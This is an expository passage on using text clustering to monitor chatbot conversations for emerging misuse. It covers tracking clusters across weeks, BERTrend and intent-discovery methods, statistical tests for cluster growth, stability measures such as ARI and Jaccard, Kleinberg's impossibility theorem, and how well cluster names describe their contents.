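To detect a new or growing group, an analyst has to identify the same cluster in different weeks. One way is to run k-means once, keep the centres fixed, and assign every later text to the nearest one. The counts are then comparable because the borders between groups don't move. But k-means assigns every text to an existing group, even when the content is new. In the earlier example, the points 1, 2, 3 and 9, 10, 11 have centres at 2 and 10. If three new texts arrive at 5, they all join the lower group, whose count doubles from three to six. The old category seems to have grown, when in fact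 a new one has appeared near it. The lower group's average distance to its centre is a better clue to the new category here, since it rises from 0.67 to 1.83.

The alternative is to cluster each week from scratch. New groups can then form, but the cluster numbers don't carry over, so this week's cluster 212 is unrelated to last week's. The analyst has to match clusters between weeks, usually by pairing those with similar centres and treating any without a good match as new. If an old cluster splits, this method can mistake one of the parts for a new category. For example, last week's run might produce one cluster of 60 questions about gift cards, and this week's run two clusters of 30, one about lost codes and one about buying in bulk. If the lost-code cluster matches the old one, buying in bulk looks like a new and possibly suspicious category, although people asked the same things in both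 weeks. Even with identical texts, k-means can produce such a split if it starts from different centres.

An analyst can quickly check whether an apparently new cluster is a split from an old one by assigning its texts to last week's cluster centres. If the texts lie about as close to one old centre as that cluster's own members did, and the old cluster has shrunk by about as many texts as the new one contains, the new cluster is almost certainly a split. If the texts are far from every old centre, the case for a new category is much stronger.

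Incremental assignment avoids the matching problem because it never re-clusters from scratch. The Oracle support system works this way, and Pattnayak and colleagues chose the design because repeated re-clustering made it hard to follow an issue over time. Their system labels a recently formed cluster "emerging" while its activity rises. It splits clusters that have spread out, and it uses a language model to decide whether to merge two clusters whose centres have a cosine similarity above 0.92. A small cluster that has received nothing for 30 days becomes a candidate for archiving. These rules are sensible, but a merge makes a cluster suddenly larger, so anyone reading a growth chart also needs a log of merges and splits.

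Language models can make the assignments directly, with mixed results. *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15,354 news articles about six major stories, such as the California wildfires. Within each seven-day window, a model took the articles in order and either put each one under an existing topic or opened a new topic. Models with at least 70 billion parameters scored between 82 and 87 out of 100 on a measure of whether articles were grouped correctly, but they got the number of topics exactly right in 51% of cases at best. The second result is more worrying for finding new categories, because an extra topic is a false detection and a missing one can mean that a new event was filed under an old topic. In one error, a model merged "Republican debates" and "Iowa caucus" into a single topic. Small models also got worse as the volume grew, falling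 from 86 with one article per event to 68 with ten. The large models in the test date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

### Trends and shifts with BERTrend

*BERTrend* (Boutaleb, Picault and Grosjean, 2024) builds a complete trend detector from re-clustering. It runs BERTopic separately on each slice of time and compares that slice's topics with the existing ones. If a topic's highest cosine similarity to an existing topic is at least 0.7, its documents join that existing topic. Otherwise, the topic counts as new. Each topic keeps its original centre, which stops it from drifting into a different subject.

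The program then tracks a popularity score. New documents add to a topic's score one for one. If a period brings none, the program multiplies the score by e^(−0.01 × Δt²), where Δt is the number of days since the last update. After a two-day gap the topic loses 4% of its popularity, but at the ten-day mark that step alone removes 63%. Finally, the program compares each score with all the scores in a recent window:

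| Popularity | Recent direction | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Below the 10th percentile | Any | Noise |
| 10th to 50th percentile | Rising | Weak signal |
| 10th to 50th percentile | Falling | Noise |
| Above the 50th percentile | Any | Strong signal |

On 184,811 New York Times articles, this method produced about 10 to 20 weak signals every two days, few enough for a person to read. Covid-19 appeared as a new topic in January 2020 and went from a weak signal to a strong one within days. Boutaleb and colleagues also tried giving the program a written topic, "Diseases, Outbreaks, Illnesses, Viruses", and collecting every article similar enough to it. That version found an article of 6 January about a mysterious pneumonia-like virus, 12 days before the automatic version detected the outbreak. But it matched articles more loosely, so it also collected a November 2019 report of a virus closing schools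 in Colorado, and it required someone to think of disease in advance.

The automatically detected Covid topic then showed the splitting problem. Its popularity began to fall around March 2020, when the news was full of the pandemic, because articles about different aspects of the pandemic were forming their own topics. An analyst who followed only the original topic would have concluded that interest was fading. The amount of splitting depends strongly on the matching threshold. At values of 0.5 to 0.6, a few giant topics absorbed much of the rest, and from 0.8 upwards the program produced very many tiny ones.

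The labels only rank topics against each other by percentile. They aren't statistical tests, so some topics will be in the weak-signal band even in a week when nothing real has changed. Boutaleb and colleagues set the minimum cluster size to two, so a pair of similar articles can start a topic. They acknowledge that weak signals and noise behave much alike, and that the field has no accepted benchmark for telling them apart. Their evidence consists of cases like Covid, whose outcomes are now known. Such cases show that the method can catch something important, but not how many weak signals came to nothing or how many important developments it missed.

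BERTrend's labels also depend on how many documents a topic gets, so they would miss the product reviews that turned fraudulent without becoming more numerous. *Narrative Shift Detection* (2025) describes a method for that situation, which looks for times when the mix of words within a known topic changes and identifies the words that contribute most to the change. It then picks the five documents from the new period that use those words most, and has Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, compare them with the topic's ten main words from the previous period. This method would probably detect the diet pill's name, but it would miss a change of purpose that didn't affect the vocabulary. Because the five documents are selected for being unusual, they also can't show how much the rest of the topic has changed.

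### New intent discovery

Companies that run chatbots face a narrower version of the problem. They have a list of request types, or intents, with labelled examples, and they want to find the types missing from the list. This task is called new intent discovery, and *NILC* (Wang, Yang and Lin, 2025) defines it as sorting unlabelled requests into both known and unknown intents. In the typical benchmark, at most 10% of the training texts have labels, and those labels cover at most 75% of the intents.

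Labels for the known types help a lot in finding the others, because the program learns from them which differences matter. On 77 types of banking request, NILC put 81.1% of texts in the right group with labels and 59.5% without. On a general set of 150 intents, the figures were 91.9% and 78.4%. This is encouraging for safety teams, which usually have labelled examples of older misuse.

NILC is a modified k-means in which each cluster has two centres, the usual average of its embeddings and the embedding of a summary that a language model writes from about ten examples. The model also rewrites the texts whose cluster is least certain. For example, it rewrote the programming question "Confusion regarding laziness" as a question about laziness in functional programming languages like Haskell, which is much easier to place. The new wording replaces the old only if it fits the clusters better.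 Rewriting works well on a benchmark where every text belongs to one of the categories, but it could be harmful in monitoring. The model is told to write "a perfect, unambiguous example of the chosen theme", so it may turn a strange request that is the first sign of a new category into a normal example of an existing one.

The benchmarks are easier than real traffic in other ways. Wang and colleagues gave their program the true number of intents and used test sets in which the intents were about equally common. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Real-world Scenario*, object that most work in the field assumes such equal sizes, whereas real requests have a few very common types and many rare ones. They built three unbalanced datasets to test methods under these conditions.

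*Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for Open-World Intent Discovery Under an evolving Label Space* (Pisante and Formentin, 2026) tests a setting closer to monitoring, in which new intents arrive in successive batches. The system treats a text as possibly new only if three conditions hold: a classifier has low confidence in every known intent, the system's internal representation of the text is uncertain, and few known texts lie nearby. It then clusters these candidates and adds a cluster to the list of intents only if it is large, dense and fairly certain. When the system started with all 50 initial intents and then received two batches of 50 more, 84% to 88% of the texts it flagged as new were new, and it found 51% to 57% of the new texts.

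The clusters were much worse than the flags, with an ARI of about zero, no better than chance. Pisante and Formentin attribute this mainly to the system leaving uncertain texts unresolved. That explains part of the low score, but the clusters it did accept were also uneven. Over 90% of the texts in the best clusters shared an intent, compared with 19% to 60% in the more mixed ones. The system can often flag a request as unfamiliar without being able to identify what new kind of request it is.

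One of their experiments is relevant to fixed centres. When they made the system assign doubtful texts to known intents, the share of new texts it found fell by 14 percentage points, and its flags became less accurate.

A larger share of the flags would also be false alarms in real traffic, because new requests are presumably much rarer there than in this test. Most of the scam classifier's flags in the first section were false alarms for the same reason.

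### Testing whether growth is more than chance

Suppose that a cluster with fixed borders holds 12 texts in one weekly sample of 100,000 conversations and 30 in the next. If its prevalence hasn't changed, each of the 42 texts was equally likely to come from either week, as with a fair coin. The probability that 30 or more come from the second week is

P = [C(42, 30) + C(42, 31) + … + C(42, 42)] / 2^42 ≈ 0.004

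where C(42, j) is the number of ways to choose j texts out of 42. For a cluster that the analyst had picked in advance, this would be strong evidence of growth. But a monitoring team looks at every cluster and notices the ones that jump. Among 2,000 clusters of this size with no real change, about 2,000 × 0.004 = 8 would jump this much every week.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 2,000 tests the threshold becomes 0.000025, and a cluster that starts at 12 texts has to reach 43 to pass. This eliminates nearly all false alarms but also misses most real discoveries. The table shows the results for a category that really has grown two and a half times, from an expected 12 texts to an expected 30, when the two samples again contain 42 of its texts in total.

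| Rule for raising an alarm | Texts needed in the second week, out of 42 | False alarms per week among 2,000 unchanged clusters | Chance of catching the real rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold, no correction | 27 | 88 | 88% |
| A jump at least as large as 12 to 30 | 30 | 8 | 58% |
| Bonferroni correction | 35 | 0.02 | 6% |

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a less strict correction, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged clusters instead of trying to avoid every one. With the limit at 10%, it would flag the rise from 12 to 30 only if it flagged at least 80 clusters in total. The procedure is useful when many things change at once, as they might before an election, but it does little to help detect one small scam in an otherwise quiet week.

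Testing fewer clusters helps more. If the team chooses 50 clusters in advance because their subjects are worrying, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.001 and the chance of catching the rise goes up from 6% to 31%. The drawback is that a new scam may be growing in one of the 1,950 clusters left untested. Larger samples help without that drawback. With twice as many conversations each week and the same 2,000 clusters, the chance is a little under half. At Clio's 2024 prices, the extra 100,000 conversations would cost about $49 a week. The clusters have to stay the same, because Clio's usual practice of creating more clusters for a larger sample would spread the additional texts over more groups and cancel much of the gain.

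The coin-flip calculation also assumes that the texts are independent, which is often untrue of chatbot traffic. If one existing user sends 18 similar requests, a cluster can grow from 12 texts to 30 with no new users. Counting accounts instead of texts solves this, but it also hides a lone operator using one account. News events and school terms change the size of many clusters at once, so there will probably be more than eight false alarms, and comparing with several earlier weeks is safer than comparing with one. The analyst should also set the cluster borders using earlier data. Clusters fitted to the second week's texts will be centred where those texts happen to be dense, so some will seem to have grown since the first week for that reason alone.

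## Whether the same clusters come back, and whether that makes them real

Comparing clusters from different weeks makes sense only if they would have stayed much the same had the traffic not changed, and often they wouldn't have. Stability is how far the same clusters return when the seed, sample, settings or embedding model change. (The seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the starting centres in k-means.) Many analysts treat a cluster that keeps returning as a real category, but that claim needs separate evidence.

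### Measuring agreement between two runs

The numbers used to label clusters are arbitrary, so the usual measures of agreement between runs are based on pairs of texts. Suppose one run divides six texts into {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, and another divides them into {a, b} and {c, d, e, f}. Six texts make 15 pairs. The first run groups 6 of these pairs together and the second groups 7. Four pairs are together in both runs (ab, de, df and ef), and 6 are apart in both. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which two runs agree, which here is 10/15, or 0.67.

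Random clusterings agree on many pairs too. *Adjusted Concordance Index* (2015) notes that the Rand index approaches its upper limit as the number of clusters grows, because almost all pairs are then apart in both runs. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that share a cluster in both runs. E is the number expected by chance, the product of the two runs' counts divided by the total number of pairs, or 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8. M is the average of the two counts, 6.5. The ARI is therefore (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. It is this low even though the runs group only one text differently, which would barely affect the ARI in a large corpus.

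The ARI can stay high even when a small cluster is lost. *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (Warrens and van der Hoef, 2019) shows that scores of this kind mostly reflect agreement on the large clusters. A cluster of 800 texts contains 319,600 pairs, while a cluster of 100 contains 4,950. *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity* (2025) uses an example with clusters of 800, 100 and 100, and swaps members between the two small ones. Once half of each has changed places, the distinction between them is gone, but the ARI works out at 0.96. *Riemannian Optimization on Relaxed Indicator Matrix Manifold* (2025) calls the ARI robust to differences in cluster size, which is hard to reconcile with this example.

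Monitoring can produce more extreme cases. Suppose 10,000 conversations form 99 clusters of 100 and five clusters of 20, and one of the clusters of 20 contains a scam. If the next run merges that cluster into one of the clusters of 100 and changes nothing else, the ARI between the two runs is 0.998.

To check a single cluster, an analyst can find its best match in each of the other runs and compute the Jaccard index:

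J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of texts in both clusters divided by the number in at least one. For {a, b, c} and {a, b} it is 2/3. For the scam and the cluster that absorbed it, it is 20/120, or 0.17, so the loss is obvious.

Mezghiche (2025) used this measure in *Rare Genomic Subtype Discovery from RNA-seq via Autoencoder Embeddings and Stability-Aware Clustering*, a study of gene activity in 146 kidney tumours. By an overall quality score, the best division was into two groups, of 69 and 77 patients. With five groups, the smallest cluster, of only 10 patients, was the most stable. Its average Jaccard index over 20 seeds was 0.79, while the other four scored between 0.44 and 0.76. The search covered 54 clusters over nine values of k, so a few high scores are less surprising than they would be in a single test. Every run used the same patients, so the cluster might not appear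 in new ones.

### What changes the clusters

Changing the random seed can be enough to change the clusters. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of how the QAnon conspiracy movement harms relationships, ran three topic models three times each on 12,747 posts, with 50 topics each time. The ARI between runs was 0.87 for BERTopic and 0.14 for LDA. The third method, which uses GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, to find the topics, scored 0.53, so using a language model doesn't by itself make the results repeatable. With LDA, the effect of the seed also depends on the number of topics. Of the numbers that *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) tried, the effect was greatest with 5 topics and smallest with 200.

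*TriTopic* (Egger, 2026) puts the ARI between runs of standard implementations at about 0.72 and gives this as a reason for developing a new method. But its benchmark measures stability differently, by scoring each run against human labels and reporting how much the score varies over three seeds. The scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, and their standard deviation was 0.026 for BERTopic and 0.007 for TriTopic. This is a much weaker test than comparing the runs with each other, because one run could merge sport with business, another could merge politics with technology, and both might get the same score.

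TriTopic makes its results more repeatable by clustering the texts several times and recording the share of runs in which each pair lands in the same cluster. It then builds the final clusters from those shares. This is a sensible way to get a stable overview, but it can merge a small group into its neighbours if the group separates from them in only a minority of runs.

The clusters also depend on the settings. Compton (2025), in *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models*, collected results from 1,140 runs of BERTopic on two corpora, varying the number of neighbours in UMAP and the minimum cluster and topic sizes. In one set of runs on the larger corpus, the number of sentences left without a topic ranged from 41,846 to 62,180, so at least 20,334 sentences had a topic in one run and none in another. Some of that difference may come from BERTopic's randomness rather than the settings. Compton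 doesn't compare the clusters by ARI, so it isn't clear how much the remaining sentences moved between topics.

Compton also contrasts BERTopic with k-means on the grounds that k-means should give the same result each time for a given k, which is true only if the starting centres are the same too. In the earlier example of seven points on a line, two different starts gave two different clusterings.

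A new sample shifts the cluster centres slightly, which moves the borders, so texts near a border change clusters. Von Luxburg (2010) calls this jittering in *Clustering stability*. If k-means has a single best solution, jittering shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so 100 times as many texts reduce it to about a tenth. Jumping happens when k-means starts from different centres and settles on entirely different solutions. According to von Luxburg, jumping probably affects measured stability more than jittering does.

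An analyst can measure the effect of sampling by clustering several random subsets and comparing the results on the texts they share. The subset size is hard to choose. Nearly identical subsets will give similar results simply because they share most of their texts, while small ones can lose the structure the analyst is looking for. For example, a scam with 12 texts in the corpus has about six in a random half, which may be below the minimum cluster size.

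The embedding model can matter a lot, though direct evidence is scarce. *Triples and Knowledge-Infused Embeddings for Clustering and Classification of Scientific Documents* (Arcan, 2026) used four models to cluster the same 5,000 scientific abstracts and compared the clusters with the papers' subject labels. The best ARI was 0.47 for MPNet, which Clio used in 2024, and 0.44 for the smaller MiniLM. SPECTER and SciBERT, which specialise in scientific text, did worse, at 0.42 and 0.30. Arcan used the labels to choose the number of clusters, which would inflate all four scores.

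These scores compare each model's clusters with the labels, so they don't show how far the models agree with each other. Two clusterings that both score about 0.45 could be nearly identical or make quite different mistakes. A team that wants to know whether its clusters depend on the embedding model would have to compute the ARI between the two clusterings and the Jaccard index for each small cluster it cares about.

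In one of Arcan's examples, a field gets its own cluster in one clustering but not in another. When k-means clustered the plain abstracts, quantum physics papers made up 22% of a cluster that was mostly about condensed-matter physics. After Arcan added short factual statements extracted from each abstract, quantum physics became the main subject of its own cluster, accounting for 220 of its 347 papers. But the best clustering had six clusters for the plain abstracts and ten for the longer texts, so the larger number of clusters may explain the change just as well as the added text.

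### Why a recurring cluster need not be a real category

Some researchers use stability to choose the number of clusters. *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025), for example, settled on 20 topics after comparing runs with different random starts. The idea is attractive because nobody has to define a good cluster first. It is only a short step from there to the following argument:

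1. Repeated runs put nearly the same texts in one cluster.
2. If those texts weren't a real category, the runs would have disagreed.
3. Therefore the texts are a real category.

How strongly recurring clusters suggest a real category depends on what the analyst varied between runs. Ten runs with different seeds still use the same texts, summaries and embeddings, so a mistake in any of these can affect all ten. If the summarising model describes both honest and fraudulent fundraising as "writing a charity appeal", the two will probably share a cluster in every run.

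The main weakness is the claim that runs would disagree if there were no category. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál studied algorithms that always find the lowest value of the quantity they minimise, such as the sum of squared distances in k-means. They proved that, with enough data, such an algorithm is stable whenever a single clustering gives the lowest value. This can happen even when the data contain no groups.

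Their simplest example is a set of points spread evenly along a line. Requests for help with essays might be spread this way, from students who want a draft checked to students who want the whole essay written. With k = 4, the best solution cuts the line into four equal parts, and every large sample leads to the same cuts. The last quarter would look like a stable category of cheating, but no gap separates it from the other requests. With k = 5, its border would move from 75% to 80% of the way along the line, and the new cluster would be just as stable.

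Another of their examples does contain groups. Half of the points are spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the other half between 12 and 16. With k = 3, k-means has to split one of the two groups, and either choice is equally good. Different samples lead to different choices, and this instability correctly suggests that k is wrong. But if the upper group is slightly larger, splitting it gives a lower sum of squared distances. With enough data, the algorithm then splits that group every time, so the result is stable even though k is still wrong.

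Four years later, von Luxburg argued that this discouraging result is partly an artefact of the idealised algorithm. Actual k-means often settles on a suboptimal solution that depends on the starting centres. Suppose there are two well-separated groups, k is 3, and each group gets at least one starting centre. The algorithm then splits one group in about half of the runs and the other group in the rest, so the runs disagree, as the argument from recurrence requires.

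This defence works for simple data but doesn't help much with chatbot conversations. The proof covers two bell-shaped groups on a line, and von Luxburg expects the conclusion to hold for around ten well-separated clusters but not for a hundred. Clio can produce many thousands. If k is too small, whether the results are stable depends on fine details of the data. A safety team probably has too few clusters for some kinds of misuse and too many for ordinary requests, so a single stability score would be very hard to interpret.

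Disagreement between runs is better evidence that a border is arbitrary than agreement is evidence of a gap. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that if a clustering is unstable, many points must lie near its borders. The reverse doesn't hold, because they also found stable clusterings whose borders run through crowded regions. Von Luxburg considers those counterexamples rather artificial, though, and expects stable borders to run through sparse regions in most practical cases.

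An analyst can at least check how stable the clusters would be if the data had no groups. One method is to shuffle the values in each embedding dimension separately across the texts, which breaks up any groups, and then cluster the shuffled data repeatedly. If the shuffled data gives clusters about as stable as the original ones, the stability of the originals is not evidence of a category. Von Luxburg recommends some correction of this kind because instability tends to rise with k, the number of clusters, regardless of the data, but adds that the correction often made no difference in practice.

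Tests on data with a known structure show the problem more directly. In *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025), Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues generated artificial corpora from ten topics, each defined by the probability of every word. They produced 50 corpora of 1,000 documents for each of five kinds of topic, some overlapping and others completely separate. They fitted LDA to each corpus 50 times and compared the topics from different fits with each other and with the true ones.

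The repeated fits generally resembled each other more than they resembled the true topics. When the topics were completely separate, the fits matched the true ten most important words and their order about as well as they matched each other's, or slightly better, but the full word probabilities were still more repeatable than accurate. This gap is partly unavoidable, because all 50 fits of a corpus used the same documents and shared any accidents of sampling. Most stability tests on real text have the same problem, and there nobody knows the right answer.

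LDA is older than embedding-based clustering, so the gap may not be the same size for embeddings. Stability also gave some sign of the true number of topics in most of the artificial corpora. On a collection of newsgroup posts in 20 labelled categories, LDA's top words were most repeatable at about 20 topics, but a measure based on all the words gave its best score at the smallest number tried. Magsarjav and colleagues conclude that the right number depends partly on whether the reader wants a broad summary or fine distinctions.

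An unstable cluster may still be real. Twenty texts from the same scam may get their own cluster only when one of the starting centres happens to lie near them. If that happens in three runs out of ten, the cluster's average Jaccard index will be low, even though the texts belong together. Unless the safety team has planted known examples in the corpus, it can't use stability to tell which of its unstable clusters are like this, so a small cluster that appears only once can be well worth reading.

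### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

One might hope to find a clustering method so well designed that its output could be trusted without such checks. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, showed that three reasonable requirements for a method based on distances can't all hold:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the clusters unchanged.
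- **Richness:** for every possible way of dividing the texts, some set of distances produces it.
- **Consistency:** if texts in the same cluster move closer together and texts in different clusters move apart, the clusters stay the same.

If a method satisfies richness, some set of distances makes it put all the texts in one cluster, and another set makes it return two clusters, P and Q. Suppose we shrink every distance in the first set, but shrink those inside P and inside Q far more than those between them. The texts were all in one cluster and have only moved closer together, so consistency requires the method to return one cluster again. We can then scale up all the distances equally until P and Q are farther apart than in the second set, while the texts inside each are still closer together than in that set. This strengthens the second set's division into P and Q, so consistency now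 requires two clusters. But scale invariance requires the result to stay the same when all the distances are scaled up equally, so no method can satisfy all three conditions.

Dropping any one requirement removes the contradiction. Consider methods that join texts in chains, so that A and C share a cluster if both are close enough to B. They differ in when they stop joining:

| When texts are joined | Requirement broken |
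|---|---|
| Closest texts first, until k clusters remain | Richness, because the number of clusters is fixed |
| Whenever they are closer than a fixed distance | Scale invariance, because magnifying the data separates them |
| Whenever they are closer than a fixed fraction of the largest distance | Consistency |

Under the last rule, moving one text can cause two others to merge into a cluster. If three texts sit at 0, 3 and 10 on a line and the threshold is a quarter of the largest distance, the threshold is 2.5 and all three stay separate. If the third text moves to 20, the threshold rises to 5 and the first two form a cluster.

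The theorem rules out a method that satisfies all three requirements on every possible dataset. An analyst may not need such a method, and the theorem leaves open that some clusters are real. *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) points to a milder set of requirements that some methods can satisfy. These requirements keep scale invariance, drop the useless case where every text is its own cluster from richness, and relax consistency so that a cluster may split into smaller ones.

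Consistency is the most doubtful of the three requirements. In the proof, P and Q end up as two tight, distant clumps, and it seems unreasonable to insist that they are still one cluster. In *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by letting a method return a hierarchy, so the large cluster can remain with P and Q inside it. They prove that infinitely many methods satisfy hierarchical versions of all three requirements.

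Those methods can produce very different hierarchies, but all of them include clusters that are sufficiently well separated from the rest. Reasonable methods should therefore agree about a tight, isolated group, but when the data have no such group, the clusters found depend partly on the method. The guarantee doesn't cover many common methods, including average linkage and Ward's method, because they don't meet the requirements. It also doesn't cover Clio's hierarchy, because a language model builds it from the clusters' names and descriptions.

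### Clusters without gaps

Tamkin and colleagues believe that kinds of conversation blend gradually into each other. If they are right, most of Clio's clusters are parts of a continuum, like blue and green, with no true borders between them.

Arcan's scientific abstracts seem to behave similarly. HDBSCAN, which needs sparse regions to separate clusters, found only three clusters with MPNet embeddings and four with MiniLM. It left 4% and 7% of the abstracts unassigned, so it had merged most of the subjects. When Arcan replaced each abstract with the short factual statements extracted from it, the unassigned share rose to 49% with MiniLM and reached nearly 74% in one setting with SciBERT. Agreement with the subject labels was often close to zero. Arcan suspects that the embeddings fill a continuous space without clear gaps.

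That is plausible, but HDBSCAN's failure alone doesn't prove it. Handwritten digits do form distinct groups, yet in the earlier test HDBSCAN left most of the images unassigned until UMAP reduced the number of dimensions. Arcan clustered the embeddings without this step, so their many dimensions could have hidden gaps here too. Arcan also acknowledges that the minimum cluster size may have been badly chosen. UMAP might not solve the problem for text. In Egger's benchmark, BERTopic, which includes UMAP, left 15% of scientific abstracts and 28% of one set of news articles without a topic.

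The same abstracts also contained recognisable subjects. One k-means cluster held 807 papers, 771 of them about astrophysics. A category can therefore have a dense, easily recognisable core even if no empty space surrounds it. In chatbot traffic, the four hundred near-identical spam requests would form a dense group within a continuous range of ordinary marketing requests. Some borders are therefore meaningful, even though most are arbitrary.

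A cluster without natural borders can still be useful, as a postal district is. Houses don't change character at the district's border, but the district helps people find their way around and send someone to the right place. In Hennig's terms, clustering for this purpose has a constructive aim, so the test is whether the clusters help the team with its work. A cluster that isolates requests to write phishing emails is useful to a safety team even if another run would move its border a little. If it also contained requests to recognise phishing emails, it would be of little help, however stable it was.

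Repeated runs show which parts of a cluster depend on where the border falls. In the six-text example, a and b stay together in both runs, and so do d, e and f, while c moves from one cluster to the other. An analyst could describe the two cores with some confidence and treat c as a borderline text. With a real corpus, the analyst would vary the seed, the sample, the number of clusters and the embedding model, and read the texts that stay together through most of these changes.

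The size of such a cluster means much less. In the example of the evenly spread essay requests, the cluster nearest to cheating holds 25% of the requests when k is 4 and 20% when k is 5. The analyst's choice of k determines both percentages, which is another reason to measure prevalence with a classifier.

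## Whether cluster names describe what is inside

Most analysts who browse clusters see only the names and use them to decide which clusters to examine. A bad name can therefore hide a group that the algorithm found correctly. Names can fail in three ways. The texts may have too little in common for any name to fit, they may belong together but have a name that is false for many of them, or the name may be true but omit a fact that a safety team needs.

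Suppose a cluster holds 300 requests for short messages to grandparents, each claiming that a grandchild is in jail and needs bail money. The users send the same text to dozens of phone numbers. A language model names the cluster "Write emotional messages to grandparents". The group is coherent and the name is true of every request, but an analyst scanning thousands of names would overlook it.

Researchers have studied coherence much more than whether a name is useful to the person reading it.

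### Coherence scores and word intrusion

The most common coherence score for a topic's top keywords is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words a and b, it is

NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

P(a) is the share of short stretches of text, typically ten words long, that contain the word a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. Researchers measure these shares in a reference corpus such as Wikipedia. Suppose "invoice" occurs in 1% of the stretches, "payment" in 2%, and both in 0.5%. If the words were unrelated, both would occur in 0.02%, so the pair is 25 times as common as expected by chance. Its score is log(25) / −log(0.005), or 0.61. Unrelated words score 0, and words that only occur together score 1. The topic's score is the average over all pairs of its top words.

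The word intrusion test uses people instead. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) showed each person five top words from a topic, mixed with one word that was unlikely in that topic but common in another, and asked which word did not belong. Most people pick out "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. If the topic's words have nothing in common, people can only guess. In one New York Times topic, the top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic.

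When Chang and colleagues compared three topic models, the standard automated measure was how well a model predicted the words of unseen documents. The model that generally did best on this measure had the topics that people found least coherent. Coherence scores such as NPMI later became popular because they agreed with people's judgments in early tests.

That agreement was weaker for newer models. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed forty papers that proposed neural topic models. All forty claimed better coherence, but none had people evaluate it systematically. The team then compared two neural models with LDA, using at least fifteen crowdworkers per topic. The neural model D-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI. People found the intruder more often in D-VAE's topics but gave LDA's topics higher ratings. NPMI's correlation with the human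 scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the task and the corpora. When the best automated measure showed a significant difference between sets of topics, the human scores showed no corresponding difference about a fifth of the time.

Some topics from the New York Times show how far the two can diverge:

| Some of the topic's top words | NPMI | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|
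| condolences, mourns, board of directors, heartfelt, esteemed | 0.38 | 23% |
| bedroom, bath, taxes, market, listed, kitchen, broker | 0.30 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured, patients | 0.13 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, officials, county, governor | 0.09 | 100% |

People were wrong about the first two of the four topics, which are obituaries and property listings, both real kinds of text in that newspaper. Their words make sense together only to someone thinking of the newspaper. A category of fraud with its own slang could fail the intrusion test in the same way if the judges didn't know the slang. Hoyle and colleagues therefore suspect that the human tests need rethinking too.

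Researchers still widely use coherence scores. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) gives the expense of human judgements as one reason they prefer automated measures. It also introduces a human test of whether topics are distinct from each other, which word intrusion doesn't directly measure. *When Lexical Change Misleads* (2026) examined topics that change over time and found that the relationship between coherence scores and human judgement varied greatly between models and corpora. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) acknowledges the known limitations of coherence scores but still reports NPMI and two similar scores, alongside ratings and intrusion tests by a language model.

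### People and language models as judges

Keyword tests are of limited use for a system like Clio, which names clusters from summaries, but an intrusion test can use whole sentences instead. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), GPT-4.1 had to find the one sentence in five that came from a different cluster, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. It was right about 94% of the time when the other four sentences came from the centre of their cluster, but only 72% to 77% of the time when they were chosen from it at random. Clusters therefore look much more coherent to someone who reads only their most typical texts.

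In one of the errors, GPT-4.1 picked a genuine member of the cluster that was about the same topic as the others but had the opposite sentiment. The test counts this as a failure, but a safety team would want to know about such a difference. Similarly, a request to write a phishing email shares a topic with questions about spotting one but has a different purpose.

*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could use a topic model's categories. Participants read seven documents and fifteen keywords from a topic, wrote their own name for it, and then scored seven more documents from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted that name. A topic did well if these scores agreed with the topic model's ranking of the documents. NPMI was essentially uncorrelated with the results. Language models doing the same tasks were much better substitutes for human annotators, and the best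 one agreed with the other annotators about as well as a single crowdworker did.

One crowdworker is a modest standard, however. Hoyle and colleagues point out that disagreement among several people is a strong sign of a poor topic, and a substitute for one person can't show that disagreement. The topics people disagreed on most tended to be too broad or to mix several themes. The crowdworkers also weren't experts with their own research question, so a fraud investigator might judge the same groups differently.

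Two papers had people check cluster names written by a language model. In *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026), two specialists judged whether the theme given to each of 1,000 social media posts matched the post. About 90% of the themes for Bluesky posts did. Annotators may accept a plausible name too easily if they see it first. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) avoids this by having a person name 15 groups of reasoning steps without seeing the model's names. Eight names matched, six matched partly and one didn't match. The person called that group "Logical & Combinatorial Statements" and the model called it "Stating Intermediate Results". Both names could be true, because the person described what the steps contain and the model described their purpose. The purpose of a chatbot conversation is usually what matters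 for safety.

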